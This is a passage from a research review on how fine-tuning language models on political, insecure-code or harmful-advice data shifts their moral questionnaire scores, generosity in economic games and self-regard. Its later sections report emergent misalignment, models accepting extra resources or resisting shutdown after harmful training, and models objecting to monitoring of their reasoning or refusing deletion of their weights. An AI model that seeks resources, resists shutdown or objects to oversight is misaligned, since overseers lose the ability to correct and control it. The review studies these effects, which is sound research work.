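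Training without a political slant can also cause this kind of failure. A model trained on pseudoscientific advice about food safety gave extreme answers 69 per cent of the time, the highest rate in the study.

The slant also explains less of the results of a second test, which used 85 prompts that often pushed the model towards hard-right views. On a scale of extremity from 0 to 1, the starting model scored 0.09, and the right-trained and balanced economics models both scored 0.28. In a repeat of the test, the right-trained model was more extreme than the balanced one, but the balanced model's score still rose by more than half as much. The right-trained model also became more extreme on prompts that pushed towards hard-left views, from 0.11 to 0.31. These models may therefore have partly learned to argue whatever case the user set up. The eight open questions are much better evidence of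 a political effect because they contain no case to argue.

### Studies that found no clear direction

Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, expected a similar result from training on sports preferences but did not find it. He trained one copy of Qwen2.5 32B to name teams from the American South as its favourites and another to name teams from coastal states, with just under 100 examples each. He predicted that the southern model would become more conservative and the coastal one more liberal. He then asked both models nine questions, registered in advance, about how strongly they supported things such as gay marriage, immigration and the right to bear arms, on a scale from 0 to 9.

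Both trained models moved away from the starting model in much the same way. Both became more supportive of gun rights, usually a conservative position, and of abortion, usually a liberal one. The starting model had put more than 95 per cent of its probability on a single rating for eight of the nine questions, while the trained models spread theirs more widely. When Terry asked them to explain their more radical ratings, some explanations contradicted the rating or made no sense.

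He offers two explanations. The training may have taught the models to express opinions at all, since the original model usually responds that it has none. Or it may have damaged the models, so that the wider spread of ratings is partly noise. Neither effect would be political, but a researcher who had trained only the southern model could easily have mistaken its support for gun rights for a political lean.

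In *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025) raise a similar doubt about fine-tuning in general. They trained four small models (from the Llama, Mistral, Falcon and Gemma families) on four kinds of task, such as summarizing text and answering questions. For each task, they used one dataset of strongly political text and one of neutral text. They collected 2,693 sets of Political Compass scores.

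Four models, four tasks and two axes gave 32 comparisons with the starting model for each kind of text. Scores changed significantly in 24 of the 32 after training on political text and in 26 after training on neutral text. A change in score after training on political text therefore does not by itself show that the political content caused it.

But these counts show only how often scores changed, not whether the changes were similar in size or direction. For Gemma on the classification task, political text produced a highly statistically significant change on the social axis, while the change from neutral text did not meet the researchers' threshold for significance. Kamal and colleagues also chose their political datasets for having political content, not for arguing consistently for one side. So although their result is a strong reason to include a control group, it is only weak evidence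 against spillover from slanted data.

Another experiment kept the subject neutral and changed only the style. A researcher had GPT-4o mini rewrite 848 passages from an essay on evolution by the naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace in the style of Donald Trump's tweets. The same model rated almost all of the passages politically neutral, and more of the rest left-wing than right-wing. After training on the passages, GPT-4.1 scored significantly more authoritarian on the Political Compass Test.

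This result alone would not be convincing, because fine-tuning moves those scores so easily. But the effect was smaller when half of the passages kept their original wording, which suggests that the style was at least partly responsible. GPT-4o mini may also have left traces in the text that a related model can learn from, so repeating the experiment with a model from another family would be useful.

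### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from mixing two effects. Fine-tuning has a general effect, g, which may come from the format or tone of the examples, and a slanted dataset adds an effect, s, in the direction of its slant. If s is equally strong on both sides, then

left-trained shift = g + s and right-trained shift = g − s,

so s is half the distance between the two models. For GPT-4.1 on moral questions, s = (0.16 + 0.15) / 2, or about 0.16, and g is close to zero. Terry found a clear g and almost no s. Kamal and colleagues tested whether scores changed at all, which cannot separate the two.

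The formula is only a rough guide because the effects are not symmetrical. For Gemma on moral questions, it gives g = +0.035, while the balanced control moved by −0.05. Comparing models trained in opposite directions is still the most useful comparison, because it removes any general effect they share.

The studies also differ in how clearly the training data suggest a particular kind of person. The economics answers all make the same sort of argument, and the country-music answers include reasons and a recognizable personality. The sports data have no shared argument, reasons or personality. They repeat one question with nearly a hundred different favourite teams as answers, more than any real fan would have, and Southern teams also have plenty of liberal supporters. The classical-music snob falls in between, with a strong personality but no obvious party, and produced shifts in both directions.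 This pattern suggests that a consistent persona matters more than a political subject, but the comparison is not controlled because the studies used different models and tests.

The amount of training also matters. Törnberg and colleagues found that the two Qwen copies disagreed on only 3 per cent of new political questions after lighter training, compared with 41 per cent in their main experiment. Robert Graham and colleagues found larger shifts in Gemma when they trained bigger adapters for longer. Too little training could therefore hide spillover, but that is unlikely to explain the sports result, because those models had changed enough to become incoherent. By contrast, the political versions of GPT-4.1 stayed within one percentage point of the starting model on a test of school mathematics, so their shifts are harder to attribute to general damage.

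The effect of model size is less clear. Chen and colleagues found that larger models were easier to move. In Zhang and colleagues' results, the larger Llama model moved much more than the smaller one, but the larger Qwen model moved slightly less. GPT-4.1 moved about three times as much as Gemma, but it was trained through OpenAI's own service with different settings, so size is only one possible reason. Robert Graham and colleagues did not test reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. The extra steps might help such a model separate a question about a friend's broken promise from tax policy, or they might only add arguments for the same slanted answer.

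## Do care, fairness and loyalty themselves change after fine-tuning?

No published study appears to have given a model the MFQ or the moral foundations vignettes both before and after fine-tuning it on left-wing or right-wing text, which would be the direct test. Researchers who train political models usually check them with political tests. For example, Rozado (2024), in *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, trained a model called RightWingGPT on magazines such as *National Review* and on books by writers such as Roger Scruton and Thomas Sowell. The model moved right on all four political orientation tests. Scruton wrote a good deal about tradition and the sacred, so the model's authority and purity scores would also have been worth measuring.

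Robert Graham and colleagues asked their politically trained models moral questions but scored the answers only on a left–right scale. The closest evidence on separate moral foundations comes from measurements of the moral language of models trained on partisan tweets, and from MFQ results for models tested before and after harmful but non-political training.

### Moral language after partisan training

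He, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Inducing Political Bias Allows Language Models Anticipate Partisan Reactions to Controversies*, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 4.7 million tweets by American liberals and as many by conservatives. Each training example paired a tweet with an instruction to generate a liberal or a conservative perspective. This produced a single model that could generate text from either perspective on request.

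The researchers then had the original and the fine-tuned model write 1,000 responses on each of 11 topics. Five topics were disputes about COVID-19, such as lockdowns and masks, and six were subjects that members of Congress had tweeted about, such as guns and immigration. A separate classifier labelled the moral foundations in the responses and in real tweets from each side.

He and colleagues compared the two with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

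D = sum over the moral categories of p × log(p / q),

where p is a category's share of the model's moral language and q is its share in the real tweets. A divergence of 0 means the same mix. If real tweets split evenly between care and loyalty, a model with a 60–40 split would score 0.02 and one with a 90–10 split would score 0.37 (using natural logarithms). The table averages the divergences over topics.

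| Topics | Side | Original model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | Liberal | 0.51 | 0.17 |
| COVID-19 | Conservative | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| Congress | Liberal | 1.73 | 0.57 |
| Congress | Conservative | 1.88 | 0.98 |

The divergence fell for both sides on all 11 topics. Some of this improvement may have little to do with morality, because the fine-tuned model also learned to write like a Twitter user instead of a chatbot.

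Another of the paper's measures is less affected by that problem. It checks whether the model gets the direction of each partisan difference right, for instance whether its conservative voice mentions loyalty more often than its liberal voice when real conservatives do. Guessing would score about 0.5. Average accuracy rose from 0.52 to 0.80 on the COVID-19 topics and from 0.57 to 0.68 on the Congress topics. Four of the six Congress rows are identical to rows in the paper's results for emotions, which suggests a copying error in one of the two tables. The measure also ignores the size of the differences, so a model that doubled every real difference between the parties would still get a perfect score.

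Fine-tuning therefore taught the model something about how each side makes moral arguments. But every test topic was political, and the instruction still named a side during testing. A model that often appeals to loyalty in conservative tweets about immigration might still judge a disloyal friend exactly as it did before fine-tuning.

*Generative Language Models Exhibit Social Identity Biases* (2023) comes closer to loyalty itself. After fine-tuning on partisan tweets, its language models wrote more warmly about their own group and with more hostility about other groups. Hostility increased more than warmth, and sentences about the out-group became almost seven times as likely to be negative as sentences about the in-group. The effect was strongest with Republican tweets, and removing half of the hostile or half of the self-praising sentences from the training data reduced it only slightly.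 However, the models may only have been reproducing their training data, since partisan tweets are full of praise for one side and abuse of the other. The MFQ's loyalty items also don't measure hostility to outsiders.

### Emergent misalignment

A model trained on narrow harmful material can start to behave badly in general, which researchers call emergent misalignment. According to *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026), Jan Betley and colleagues first demonstrated this by training models to write insecure code. The models then gave misaligned answers to questions unrelated to code. Other researchers have since produced the same effect with bad medical, financial and sports advice.

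Costa and Vicente trained models on insecure code, which isn't political, but they gave the models moral questionnaires before and after training, which the political studies did not. They tested GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, Qwen3 235B and Qwen3.5 397B in three versions each: the original, one trained on insecure code, and a matched control trained on secure code. GPT-4o scored the models' answers to eight open questions from 0 to 100 for both alignment and coherence.

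| Model | Alignment: original | Secure code | Insecure code | Coherence: original | Secure code | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93 | 94 | 42 | 99 | 96 | 80 |
| GPT-4o | 93 | 96 | 68 | 100 | 98 | 96 |
| Qwen3 | 93 | 82 | 61 | 99 | 46 | 51 |
| Qwen3.5 | 89 | 84 | 54 | 97 | 77 | 43 |

Alignment fell in all four models after training on insecure code. But training on good code cut Qwen3's coherence by more than half, so the Qwen results probably reflect both misalignment and ordinary damage from fine-tuning.

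### More extreme and less stable answers

Costa and Vicente then gave every version the persona test that Costa and colleagues had given to 15 models, with the same 100 personas, 30 MFQ items and ten repeats. After training on insecure code, the models answered 0 or 5, the ends of the scale, much more often. GPT-4o's share of these answers rose from 19 to 73 per cent. It also rose to 48 per cent in the secure-code control, so harmless training was followed by an increase more than half as large.

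The results were different for GPT-4o on a personality questionnaire. Its share of extreme answers rose from 30 per cent to 60 after fine-tuning on insecure code, but fell to 27 after fine-tuning on secure code. How much a harmless fine-tune polarizes a model's answers apparently depends on the questionnaire, and in this comparison it polarized answers to the MFQ more.

Susceptibility, the measure of how far a persona moves a model's answers, rose by 70 per cent on average after insecure-code training. If a model stops using the middle of the scale, its answers under two personas will differ more, even if it distinguishes the personas no better than before. Likewise, if a fine-tuned model's answers as a liberal and as a conservative move further apart, the model may have become more partisan or may only be giving more extreme ratings.

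Answers also became less consistent when the same persona was asked the same question again. This consistency, called robustness, fell by 75 per cent on average after fine-tuning on insecure code and by 60 per cent after secure code. Most of the instability therefore comes from fine-tuning of either kind, but insecure code produced larger changes. When answers varied, they usually moved by one point in the secure-code models, while about half to three-quarters moved by two points or more in the insecure-code models. After insecure code, GPT-4o's repeated answers differed by at least four points in 109 of 3,000 combinations of persona and question, compared with 2 in the secure-code control and none in the original model.

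Costa and Vicente propose that this happens because harmful training erodes a model's ability to tell characters apart and to stay in one. They call this erosion persona-model collapse. A general loss of ability doesn't explain this well, because none of the four models became detectably worse at a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. GPT-4o also looked up a number in a shuffled table 300 times without a mistake, and that task has the same answer format as the MFQ.

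They looked for signs of this inside Qwen3 by recording its activations for 1,000 personas and calculating how many directions the differences between personas occupy:

participation ratio = (sum of λ)² / (sum of λ²),

where each λ is the variance along one direction. Ten equally important directions give a ratio of 10, and a single dominant one gives a ratio near 1. At the final layer, the insecure-code model's ratio was 10.5 per cent below the original's, a drop about 7 percentage points larger than the control's. Averaged over all 94 layers, the difference from the control was only half a point. This is modest support for the idea, from one model and one training run of each kind.

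The amount of polarization also depends on the training. Costa and Vicente trained two Qwen models on bad medical, financial or sports advice, with a lower learning rate. Susceptibility rose by only 4 to 16 per cent, and several of these increases were small compared with their margins of error.

### Flattened moral profiles

All of those answers came from role-played characters. Costa and Vicente also gave the MFQ to the models without a persona, which is closer to the test a politically tuned model would need. The original models showed the usual liberal-looking profile, with higher scores for care and fairness than for authority and purity. After insecure-code training, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o scored high on all five foundations, as care and fairness stayed high and the lower scores rose. Qwen3 changed in the same way but less, while Qwen3.5 kept a more varied profile with purity still low.

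We might expect a model that has turned nasty to score low on care. To see how such a model would score, Costa and Vicente had the original GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Qwen3 play eight toxic characters, including a corrupt gang enforcer and a cult lieutenant. These characters scored low on care and fairness even when they scored at the top of the scale on loyalty, authority or purity. None of their scores matched those of the insecure-code models. Costa and Vicente take this as evidence that harmful training did more than switch the models to a villainous character. But nearly all eight characters are openly cruel, which weakens the argument, because a manipulative character would claim to value care, fairness and all the other values.

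In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) report scores for each foundation. They trained GPT-4.1 on either 6,000 examples of insecure code or 800 wrong answers to trivia questions, then retrained it on the correct versions. At each stage, they gave the models the MFQ-2, presenting every statement ten times. The table converts their results to the questionnaire's 1–5 scale, treating −0.5 on their scale as full agreement.

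| Foundation | Original GPT-4.1 | After insecure code | After retraining on secure code | After wrong trivia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 5.0 | 4.9 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| Equality | 2.1 | 4.8 | 2.5 | 4.3 |
| Proportionality | 4.4 | 4.7 | 4.3 | 2.0 |
| Loyalty | 3.4 | 4.8 | 4.3 | 2.5 |
| Authority | 4.2 | 4.6 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Purity | 2.1 | 4.2 | 2.7 | 3.9 |

Fine-tuning on insecure code flattened the profile here too. The gap between the highest and lowest foundation scores shrank from 2.9 points to 0.7, and it also shrank in the two smaller versions of GPT-4.1 (from 2.4 to 1.0 and from 1.2 to 0.5). The study had no version trained only on harmless data, so we can't tell how much of this fine-tuning on any data would have caused. But retraining on secure code mostly restored the original profile, though loyalty stayed almost a point above its original score. This suggests that training on code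 does not flatten the profile by itself.

The loyalty score of 4.8 is hard to trust because it conflicts with how the model described itself. Vaugrante and colleagues also used four methods to have the models describe themselves directly, for example as loyal or disloyal. On a scale from −0.5 (fully loyal) to 0.5 (fully disloyal), GPT-4.1's self-description moved from −0.46 to −0.05, almost neutral, after insecure-code training. Its loyalty score on the MFQ-2 questionnaire rose by 1.4 points after the same training. A developer's conclusion about whether the model became more loyal would therefore depend on which measure they used.

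After the model was trained on wrong trivia answers, its care score fell from 5.0 to 2.0, while its equality and purity scores roughly doubled. The new scores are close to a reversal of the original ones. Subtracting each original score from 6 gives 1.0 for care, 3.9 for equality, 1.6 for proportionality, 2.6 for loyalty, 1.8 for authority and 3.9 for purity. The model may simply have given what it took to be wrong answers to the questionnaire as well. This need not be the whole explanation, since its written replies also became much more harmful, but its answers about purity are poor evidence that it had come to value chastity.

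### Three readings of a higher loyalty score

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on conservative essays and its loyalty score on the MFQ-30 rises from 3.0 to 3.5. The model may now give more weight to loyalty. It may instead answer every item more emphatically. Or the training may have damaged the model, so that its answers depend less on each item's content.

These explanations predict different changes in the other four scores. In the table, "more loyalty" changes only the loyalty score. "More extreme answering" doubles each score's distance from 2.5, the middle of the scale, with scores capped at 5. Under "general damage", the model's ratings for half the items no longer depend on their content and average 4.

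| Foundation | Before | More loyalty | More extreme answering | General damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 4.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| Fairness | 4.2 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 4.1 |
| Loyalty | 3.0 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Authority | 2.2 | 2.2 | 1.9 | 3.1 |
| Purity | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.7 | 2.8 |
| Gap, individualizing minus binding | 1.8 | 1.7 | 3.0 | 0.9 |

All three models have the same loyalty score, but a researcher who looked only at the gap would call the emphatic model far more liberal than before and the damaged one about as conservative as a moderate American.

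In real cases, unlike the example, a model can become more emphatic and more careless at once. The average for a foundation can also hide extreme answers to its individual items. Six ratings of 3 give a loyalty score of 3.0, and so do three 5s, a 3 and two 0s. Costa and Vicente also trained a fifth model, DeepSeek V3.1, but left it out of their main results because both versions answered most of the open questions with code. After insecure-code training, 75 per cent of its MFQ ratings were 5, compared with 32 per cent before. That change would raise the score of any foundation that started low, whatever the training data was about.

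Damage from fine-tuning and a real move to the right are the hardest explanations to tell apart, because both should raise scores for loyalty, authority and purity, the "binding" foundations. Conservatives score higher than liberals on all three, so a convincing conservative persona should too. Training a second copy of the model on left-wing essays helps to separate the two explanations. Damage should raise the binding foundations in both copies, while a political effect should raise them in the right-wing copy and lower them, or at least raise them less, in the left-wing one.

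General damage is unlikely to explain the opposite shifts that Robert Graham and colleagues found on moral questions, since those models did about as well as before on a mathematics test. It is a more plausible explanation for the results of the version they trained on food pseudoscience, whose score on the same test fell by 16 percentage points.

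## Does a model's regard for its own interests change?

None of the researchers who fine-tuned models on political text, including Robert Graham, Törnberg and Chen, reported a measure of the model's regard for its own interests. A few experiments with political prompts give some evidence about how much a model keeps for itself. The evidence on how models treat resources and shutdown, and on whether they claim to have worth, comes from models trained on other material, such as bad medical advice or statements about consciousness.

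### Own payoff

The dictator game is the simplest test of how much a player values its own payoff. One player receives a sum of money and decides how much of it to give to another player, who has no say. A player who cares only about its own money gives nothing.

In the trust game, the experimenter triples whatever the first player sends, and the second player decides how much to send back. If the first player sends $6, the second receives $18, and the first profits if the second returns more than $6. A selfish first player who expects a generous partner may therefore send a lot. This makes the amount sent a poor measure of selfishness, and the amount returned a better one.

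Moon, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans*, had language models play both games as Democrats and Republicans. They gave base models long life stories in the form of interviews, rather than fine-tuning them, and matched the stories to the demographics of real participants in earlier studies. They also told the models what year it was and filtered out implausible answers. The table compares the average amounts people gave in a 2019 dictator game with the average amounts given by one of the models, Mistral Small.

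| Giver and recipient | People | Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|
| Democrat to Democrat | 5.37 | 4.79 |
| Democrat to Republican | 2.91 | 2.63 |
| Republican to Republican | 4.68 | 4.83 |
| Republican to Democrat | 2.35 | 2.23 |

The personas favoured their own party by 2.38 on average, nearly the same as real partisans (2.40). This gap measures which strangers a player prefers, so it is closer to group loyalty than to self-regard, which concerns how much the player keeps from everyone. Averaged over both recipients, real Democrats gave about 0.6 more than real Republicans. The Democratic personas gave only 0.18 more than the Republican ones, and the direction of that difference is uncertain because another table in the paper swaps the two parties' gaps. Every persona had a party, so the results can't show whether either party's personas kept more than the model would have kept without a party.

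The favouritism depended heavily on the instructions. The 2019 instructions ended with a bold reminder of the other player's party. Replacing the wording from a 2014 study with these instructions widened the simulated gap by 1.18, while changing the year from 2014 to 2019 widened it by 0.40.

In the donation experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues, the conservative prompt cut the average donation by about three-quarters compared with no political prompt. This result is uncertain, but it is the most direct sign that a political prompt can change how much a model keeps. However, refusing to give to a charity may reflect a view of charities as much as a regard for one's own money.

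Personas do not always have much effect on what a model keeps. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLMs Want?*, a Federal Reserve working paper, tested this with open-weight models. In their version of the dictator game, the second player could reject an offer, but the first player then kept everything, so the selfish offer was still zero. Most models offered close to half. They summarized the choices with a standard formula from behavioural economics. For an offer of a share p, up to half of the pot,

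value = (1 − p) − α × (1 − 2p),

where 1 − p is the share the player keeps and α is its dislike of having more than the other player. Keeping everything is worth 1 − α and an equal split is worth 0.5, so the player prefers to split equally whenever α is above 0.5. The estimate for Mistral Small 3.1 is about 1.5, compared with about 0.4 for people in earlier experiments. Some models recognized the game and cited research on it in their explanations, so part of this generosity may be recall of what people do in such experiments.

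Cook and colleagues then tried three ways of changing the offers. They used 60 fictional Americans as personas, described by traits such as age, education and occupation but not by politics. The choice of persona explained 65 per cent of the variation in offers in Google's Gemma 3, and between 1 and 6 per cent in the other six models.

Changing the description of the task worked better. When the researchers presented the same choice as a currency trade, offers generally moved towards zero. Llama 4 Scout recommended offering about 1 per cent of the pot when it advised a player, but offered about 46 per cent when it was the player. The researchers also built control vectors from prompts about a "rationally optimizing" agent and a "fair and equitable" one. Steering the models with these vectors moved offers towards zero or towards an equal split, depending on the direction.

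A political persona could still have a larger effect than these demographic ones. Liu and colleagues found that political ideology changed models' verdicts on family quarrels, but social class did not.

Selfishness may also be more than a lack of altruism. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, steered Qwen2.5 7B along a direction for altruism and raised its average gift in a $100 dictator game from $15 to $55. Steering it the other way had a weaker effect, and strong steering away from altruism made it give more again. Steering could also change the model's words more than its choices. In a game about compensating someone for an earlier loss, it tripled a model judge's altruism ratings but raised the amount paid by only 50%. Scoring a political model's answers for selfish language could therefore be a misleading guide to how it would act.

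### Training a model to be self-interested

Fine-tuning meant to change how a model plays these games can do so. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of GPT-4o on 400 worked examples each. The first learned to maximize its own expected points. The second learned to weigh this equally with the points it would earn if the other player followed the same strategy.

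All the examples came from one game, a prisoner's dilemma in which the second player moves after seeing what the first did. The second player earns most by betraying a cooperative partner. The researchers then tested the models on this game, on a trust game, and on an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes an equal or unequal split and both get very little if the other rejects it.

| Choice | People | Original GPT-4o | Self-interested version | Moral version |
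|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates with a cooperative partner | 31% | 98% | 0% | 89% |
| Returns money in the trust game | 33% | 95% | 55% | 88% |
| Proposes an equal split | 51% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| Accepts an unequal split | 91% | 92% | 56% | 49% |

Self-interest learned in one game carried over unevenly to other games. The self-interested version betrayed every cooperative partner in the game it was trained on, but in the trust game it still returned money more than half the time, although keeping it would have earned more. It also rejected all of the most unequal offers in the ultimatum game, even though accepting was worth 15 points and rejecting only 10.

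Some of the effect carried over to a question outside games. Lu and colleagues asked the models about buying a self-driving car that would sacrifice its passengers to save more people. The self-interested version was less willing to buy one if family members would be on board, while the moral version's answers stayed the same.

Prompting was much less effective than fine-tuning. When Lu and colleagues only described GPT-4o as self-interested or moral in a prompt, it still cooperated at high rates, and the payoffs had little effect on its choices. So if a political prompt left a model's generosity unchanged, that would be weak evidence that political fine-tuning would too. But Lu and colleagues trained for self-interest deliberately, so their results show only that fine-tuning can change it, not that it changes as a side effect.

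### Resources and continuation

None of the political studies, whether they used prompts or fine-tuning, tested whether a model seeks more resources than it needs or resists being shut down. The best evidence that narrow training can change these behaviors comes from Kaplan's *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), where the training data was advice.

Kaplan wrote 30 questions about self-interest and had a language model phrase each one in six ways. The questions test whether a model would turn down resources, access, autonomy or a longer existence beyond what its task requires. Only a clear refusal counts as a good answer, so a model that hedges scores as badly as one that accepts. Another 30 questions, also phrased in six ways each, test whether the model would accept being stopped or modified.

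Kaplan fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5 9B on 6,000 questions answered with risky financial advice, and trained matched controls on prudent answers to the same questions. After the risky advice, Llama turned down extra resources or powers 41 percentage points less often than its control. Qwen, which reasons before it answers, turned them down 6 points less often than its control. Qwen's difference was marginal, and it was no longer statistically significant when Kaplan excluded replies that took no position. Training on the prudent advice alone did not change self-interest in either model.

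He also trained the models on medical advice and varied how much of it was subtly harmful. The table shows, in percentage points, how much less often each model gave the good answer than a control trained only on correct advice.

| Share of harmful advice | Self-interest, Qwen with reasoning | Self-interest, Qwen without reasoning | Self-interest, Llama | Accepting shutdown or changes, Qwen without reasoning |
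|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0 | 5 | not tested | 2 |
| 50% | 1 | 15 | not tested | 3 |
| 75% | 1 | 30 | 19 | 10 |
| 90% | 9 | 36 | 27 | 20 |
| 100% | 12 | 43 | 31 | 17 |

The two Qwen columns on self-interest show the same trained weights tested with and without reasoning. With reasoning on, the model trained on 75 per cent harmful advice looked no different from its control. With reasoning off, it gave the good answer 30 percentage points less often than the control. In a separate run at the same share of harmful advice, just 256 tokens of reasoning (a few hundred words at most) hid most of the change, cutting the difference from 21 points to 5.

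Kaplan scored the end of the reasoning as well as the answer, and found selfish reasoning followed by a good answer in less than 2 per cent of the replies, so the good answers did not seem to conceal selfish plans. One of his explanations is that the training examples contained no reasoning, so they mainly changed how the model answers directly. Less of the change also seemed to show when meaningless filler replaced the reasoning, which fits this explanation, though this result is less certain.

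When Qwen answered without reasoning, its willingness to accept extra resources or powers increased much more than its willingness to object to being stopped. A test of "self-preservation" alone could therefore miss a large change in how a model responds to an offer of more computing power.

Kaplan asked the models what they would do, but did not give them any real resources to take. His two model judges rated the questions 6 out of 7, on average, for how much they looked like a test. Answers to the questions that looked most like tests changed no less than answers to the others, which is reassuring, but an agent working on a real server might still behave differently.

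### Claims about itself

No political study tested a model's claims about its own worth either. Chua and colleagues (2026) did, after training models to claim that they are conscious. Ishikawa, Ikeda and Ohba (2026) write in *When AI Says It Feels* that the trained models expressed sadness about being shut down and a desire for lasting memory and autonomy, objected to having their reasoning monitored, and claimed to deserve moral consideration. None of these views appeared in the training text. The effect was larger in GPT-4.1 than in Qwen3 30B or DeepSeek V3.1, and the models remained cooperative on practical tasks.

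This is the clearest case of one claim about the self spreading to others. The claims are closely related, though, because human writing often describes conscious beings as wanting to go on living. Ishikawa and colleagues' own experiment is less informative about spillover, because they directly rewarded five small models for expressing feelings and a wish to continue.

In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained versions of five open-weight models to use "I" for one of five things: their weights, the running process, the whole model family, their goal or their preferences. Each version learned from 1,200 short dialogues that stated what the model is and when it would cease to exist. They filtered out any wishes, intentions or value judgements from the dialogues.

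The models then decided whether to accept proposals such as deleting every copy of the current weights or replacing the model's goal. Each version became more likely to reject the proposal that would end whatever it had learned to call "I". The rejection rate rose by 52 percentage points for the version that had learned to call the running process "I", 45 for weights, 27 for the model family, 24 for preferences and 8 for the goal. Self-protection did not rise in general. When a proposal would end something else, the trained models rejected it less often than the original models did in 14 of 20 comparisons.

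Training models to identify with their weights changed how often they approved of being shut down, and the direction of the change depended on what would replace them. When the proposal was to shut down the current deployment and hand its work to an identical copy, the trained models approved 74 per cent of the time, compared with 47 per cent for the original models. When an unrelated model would take over, they approved only 18 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for the original models. A developer who asked only about the identical copy would conclude that the training had made the model easier to shut down.

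Vaugrante and colleagues measured something closer to moral self-esteem. For each moral foundation, they had GPT-4.1 place itself between two opposites, such as caring and harmful. In the table, their results run from 0 to 1, where 1 means the model placed itself fully at the virtuous end and 0 means fully at the opposite end.

| Foundation | Original GPT-4.1 | After insecure code | After retraining on secure code | After wrong trivia |
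|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.30 |
| Equality | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.24 |
| Proportionality | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.76 | 0.29 |
| Loyalty | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.91 | 0.27 |
| Authority | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| Purity | 0.92 | 0.46 | 0.83 | 0.29 |

After training on insecure code, the model's average scores are near the middle of the scale, but the standard deviations are 0.43 to 0.48, close to the maximum possible 0.5. The model must therefore have answered mostly at the two ends, claiming a virtue in some answers and the opposite in others. This could reflect a divided self-image or damage from the training.

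The self-ratings and the questionnaire gave conflicting results on equality, as they did on loyalty. After GPT-4.1 was trained on insecure code, its MFQ-2 equality score more than doubled, but its rating of itself as equal-minded fell by half.

The self-ratings partly reflect how models behave. Across 15 versions of GPT-4.1, including its smaller variants, models that described themselves as more harmful tended to write more harmful replies, with a rank correlation of 0.79. But the ratings don't measure a model's regard for its own interests, since a model could call itself cruel and still insist that its interests count.

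### From bad advice to political views

Kaplan's models became more self-interested after training on harmful medical and financial advice, even though the advice contained nothing about a model's own resources. A political dataset that never mentions the model's interests could have the same effect, but it is much less certain that it would. Kaplan's controls, trained on good advice, did not become more self-interested, so the harm in the advice caused the change, and a developer's political examples need not be harmful.

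The economics answers that Robert Graham and colleagues used were factually defensible, so they are more like the good advice. But their right-leaning model gave extreme answers to open questions far more often than their left-leaning one, which resembles emergent misalignment. If the right-leaning model also turned out to be more self-interested, its extremity would be a more likely cause than its views on taxation. It would be useful to compare it with the version trained on the same content in a chatbot's tone, which rarely gave extreme answers.

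It is also hard to predict which political viewpoint would make a model more self-interested. Real Republicans gave less than real Democrats in both of the dictator games that Moon and colleagues simulated, but the research on charity that Abdulhai and colleagues cite suggests the opposite. Right-wing writers praise both profit and sacrifice for one's country, while left-wing writers praise sharing but also urge workers to fight for their own interests. A model could therefore learn self-interest or generosity from either side, depending on which texts its developer chose.

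The wording of the training examples could matter as much as their politics. "I am a socialist" is a claim about what the speaker is, as well as a political view. Hao and Ho's results suggest that a model trained on many such statements might resist changes to its politics, even if it became no more attached to its weights or its running process. If so, a model trained on "I am a conservative" should resist just as much, while one trained on dry answers about tax policy should not resist as much.

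## Why would political training move moral judgement?

When Robert Graham and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers about economics, its answers to moral questions changed too. Four mechanisms could produce such a change. The training may give the model the character of someone who would write those answers. Political and moral concepts may overlap inside the model, so that changing one changes the other. A small set of neurons may control the model's political stance across topics. Or fine-tuning may weaken what the developer taught the model earlier, whatever the examples are about.

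### Taking on a character

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) sets out the best-known version of the character explanation. A model that learns to predict text from millions of writers also learns to simulate many kinds of people. Later training picks out and refines one character, the helpful assistant. On this view, predicting the effect of a training example means asking what sort of character would give that answer to that question. Training on the example should make the assistant more like that character in everything else too.

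A small calculation shows how political training could change a model's moral answers. Suppose the model's answers are a mixture of two characters, a neutral economist with a weight of 90 per cent and a free-market conservative with a weight of 10 per cent. If the conservative is twice as likely as the economist to write each training answer, each answer doubles the odds of the conservative, and five answers raise its weight from 10 to 78 per cent. If the economist would score 2.4 on loyalty and the conservative 3.0, the model's loyalty score rises from 2.46 to 2.87, although none of the five answers mentioned loyalty. Real training follows the same logic but doesn't match this arithmetic exactly.

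Several odd results fit this explanation. Marks and colleagues cite a model that learned to use archaic bird names and then stated that the United States has 38 states, as a nineteenth-century writer might. They also cite inoculation prompting, in which researchers train a model on insecure code but change the prompts to request it. The broad misalignment that this training otherwise causes then disappears, as the explanation would predict, since insecure code reveals much less about the writer's character when someone has asked for it.

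Robert Graham and colleagues found a similar result outside politics. They trained GPT-4.1 on two sets of food-safety answers with the same accurate content, one in plain prose and one in the voice of a wellness magazine. A model judge then rated how credulous the answers were on other subjects, from 0 to 1. Training on the plain version changed the score on hiring questions by −0.12, while training on the wellness version changed it by +0.47. The facts were the same, so the voice must have made the difference. However, the wellness version also raised the score by 0.27 on control questions about hobbies and games, so the ratings may partly reflect writing style.

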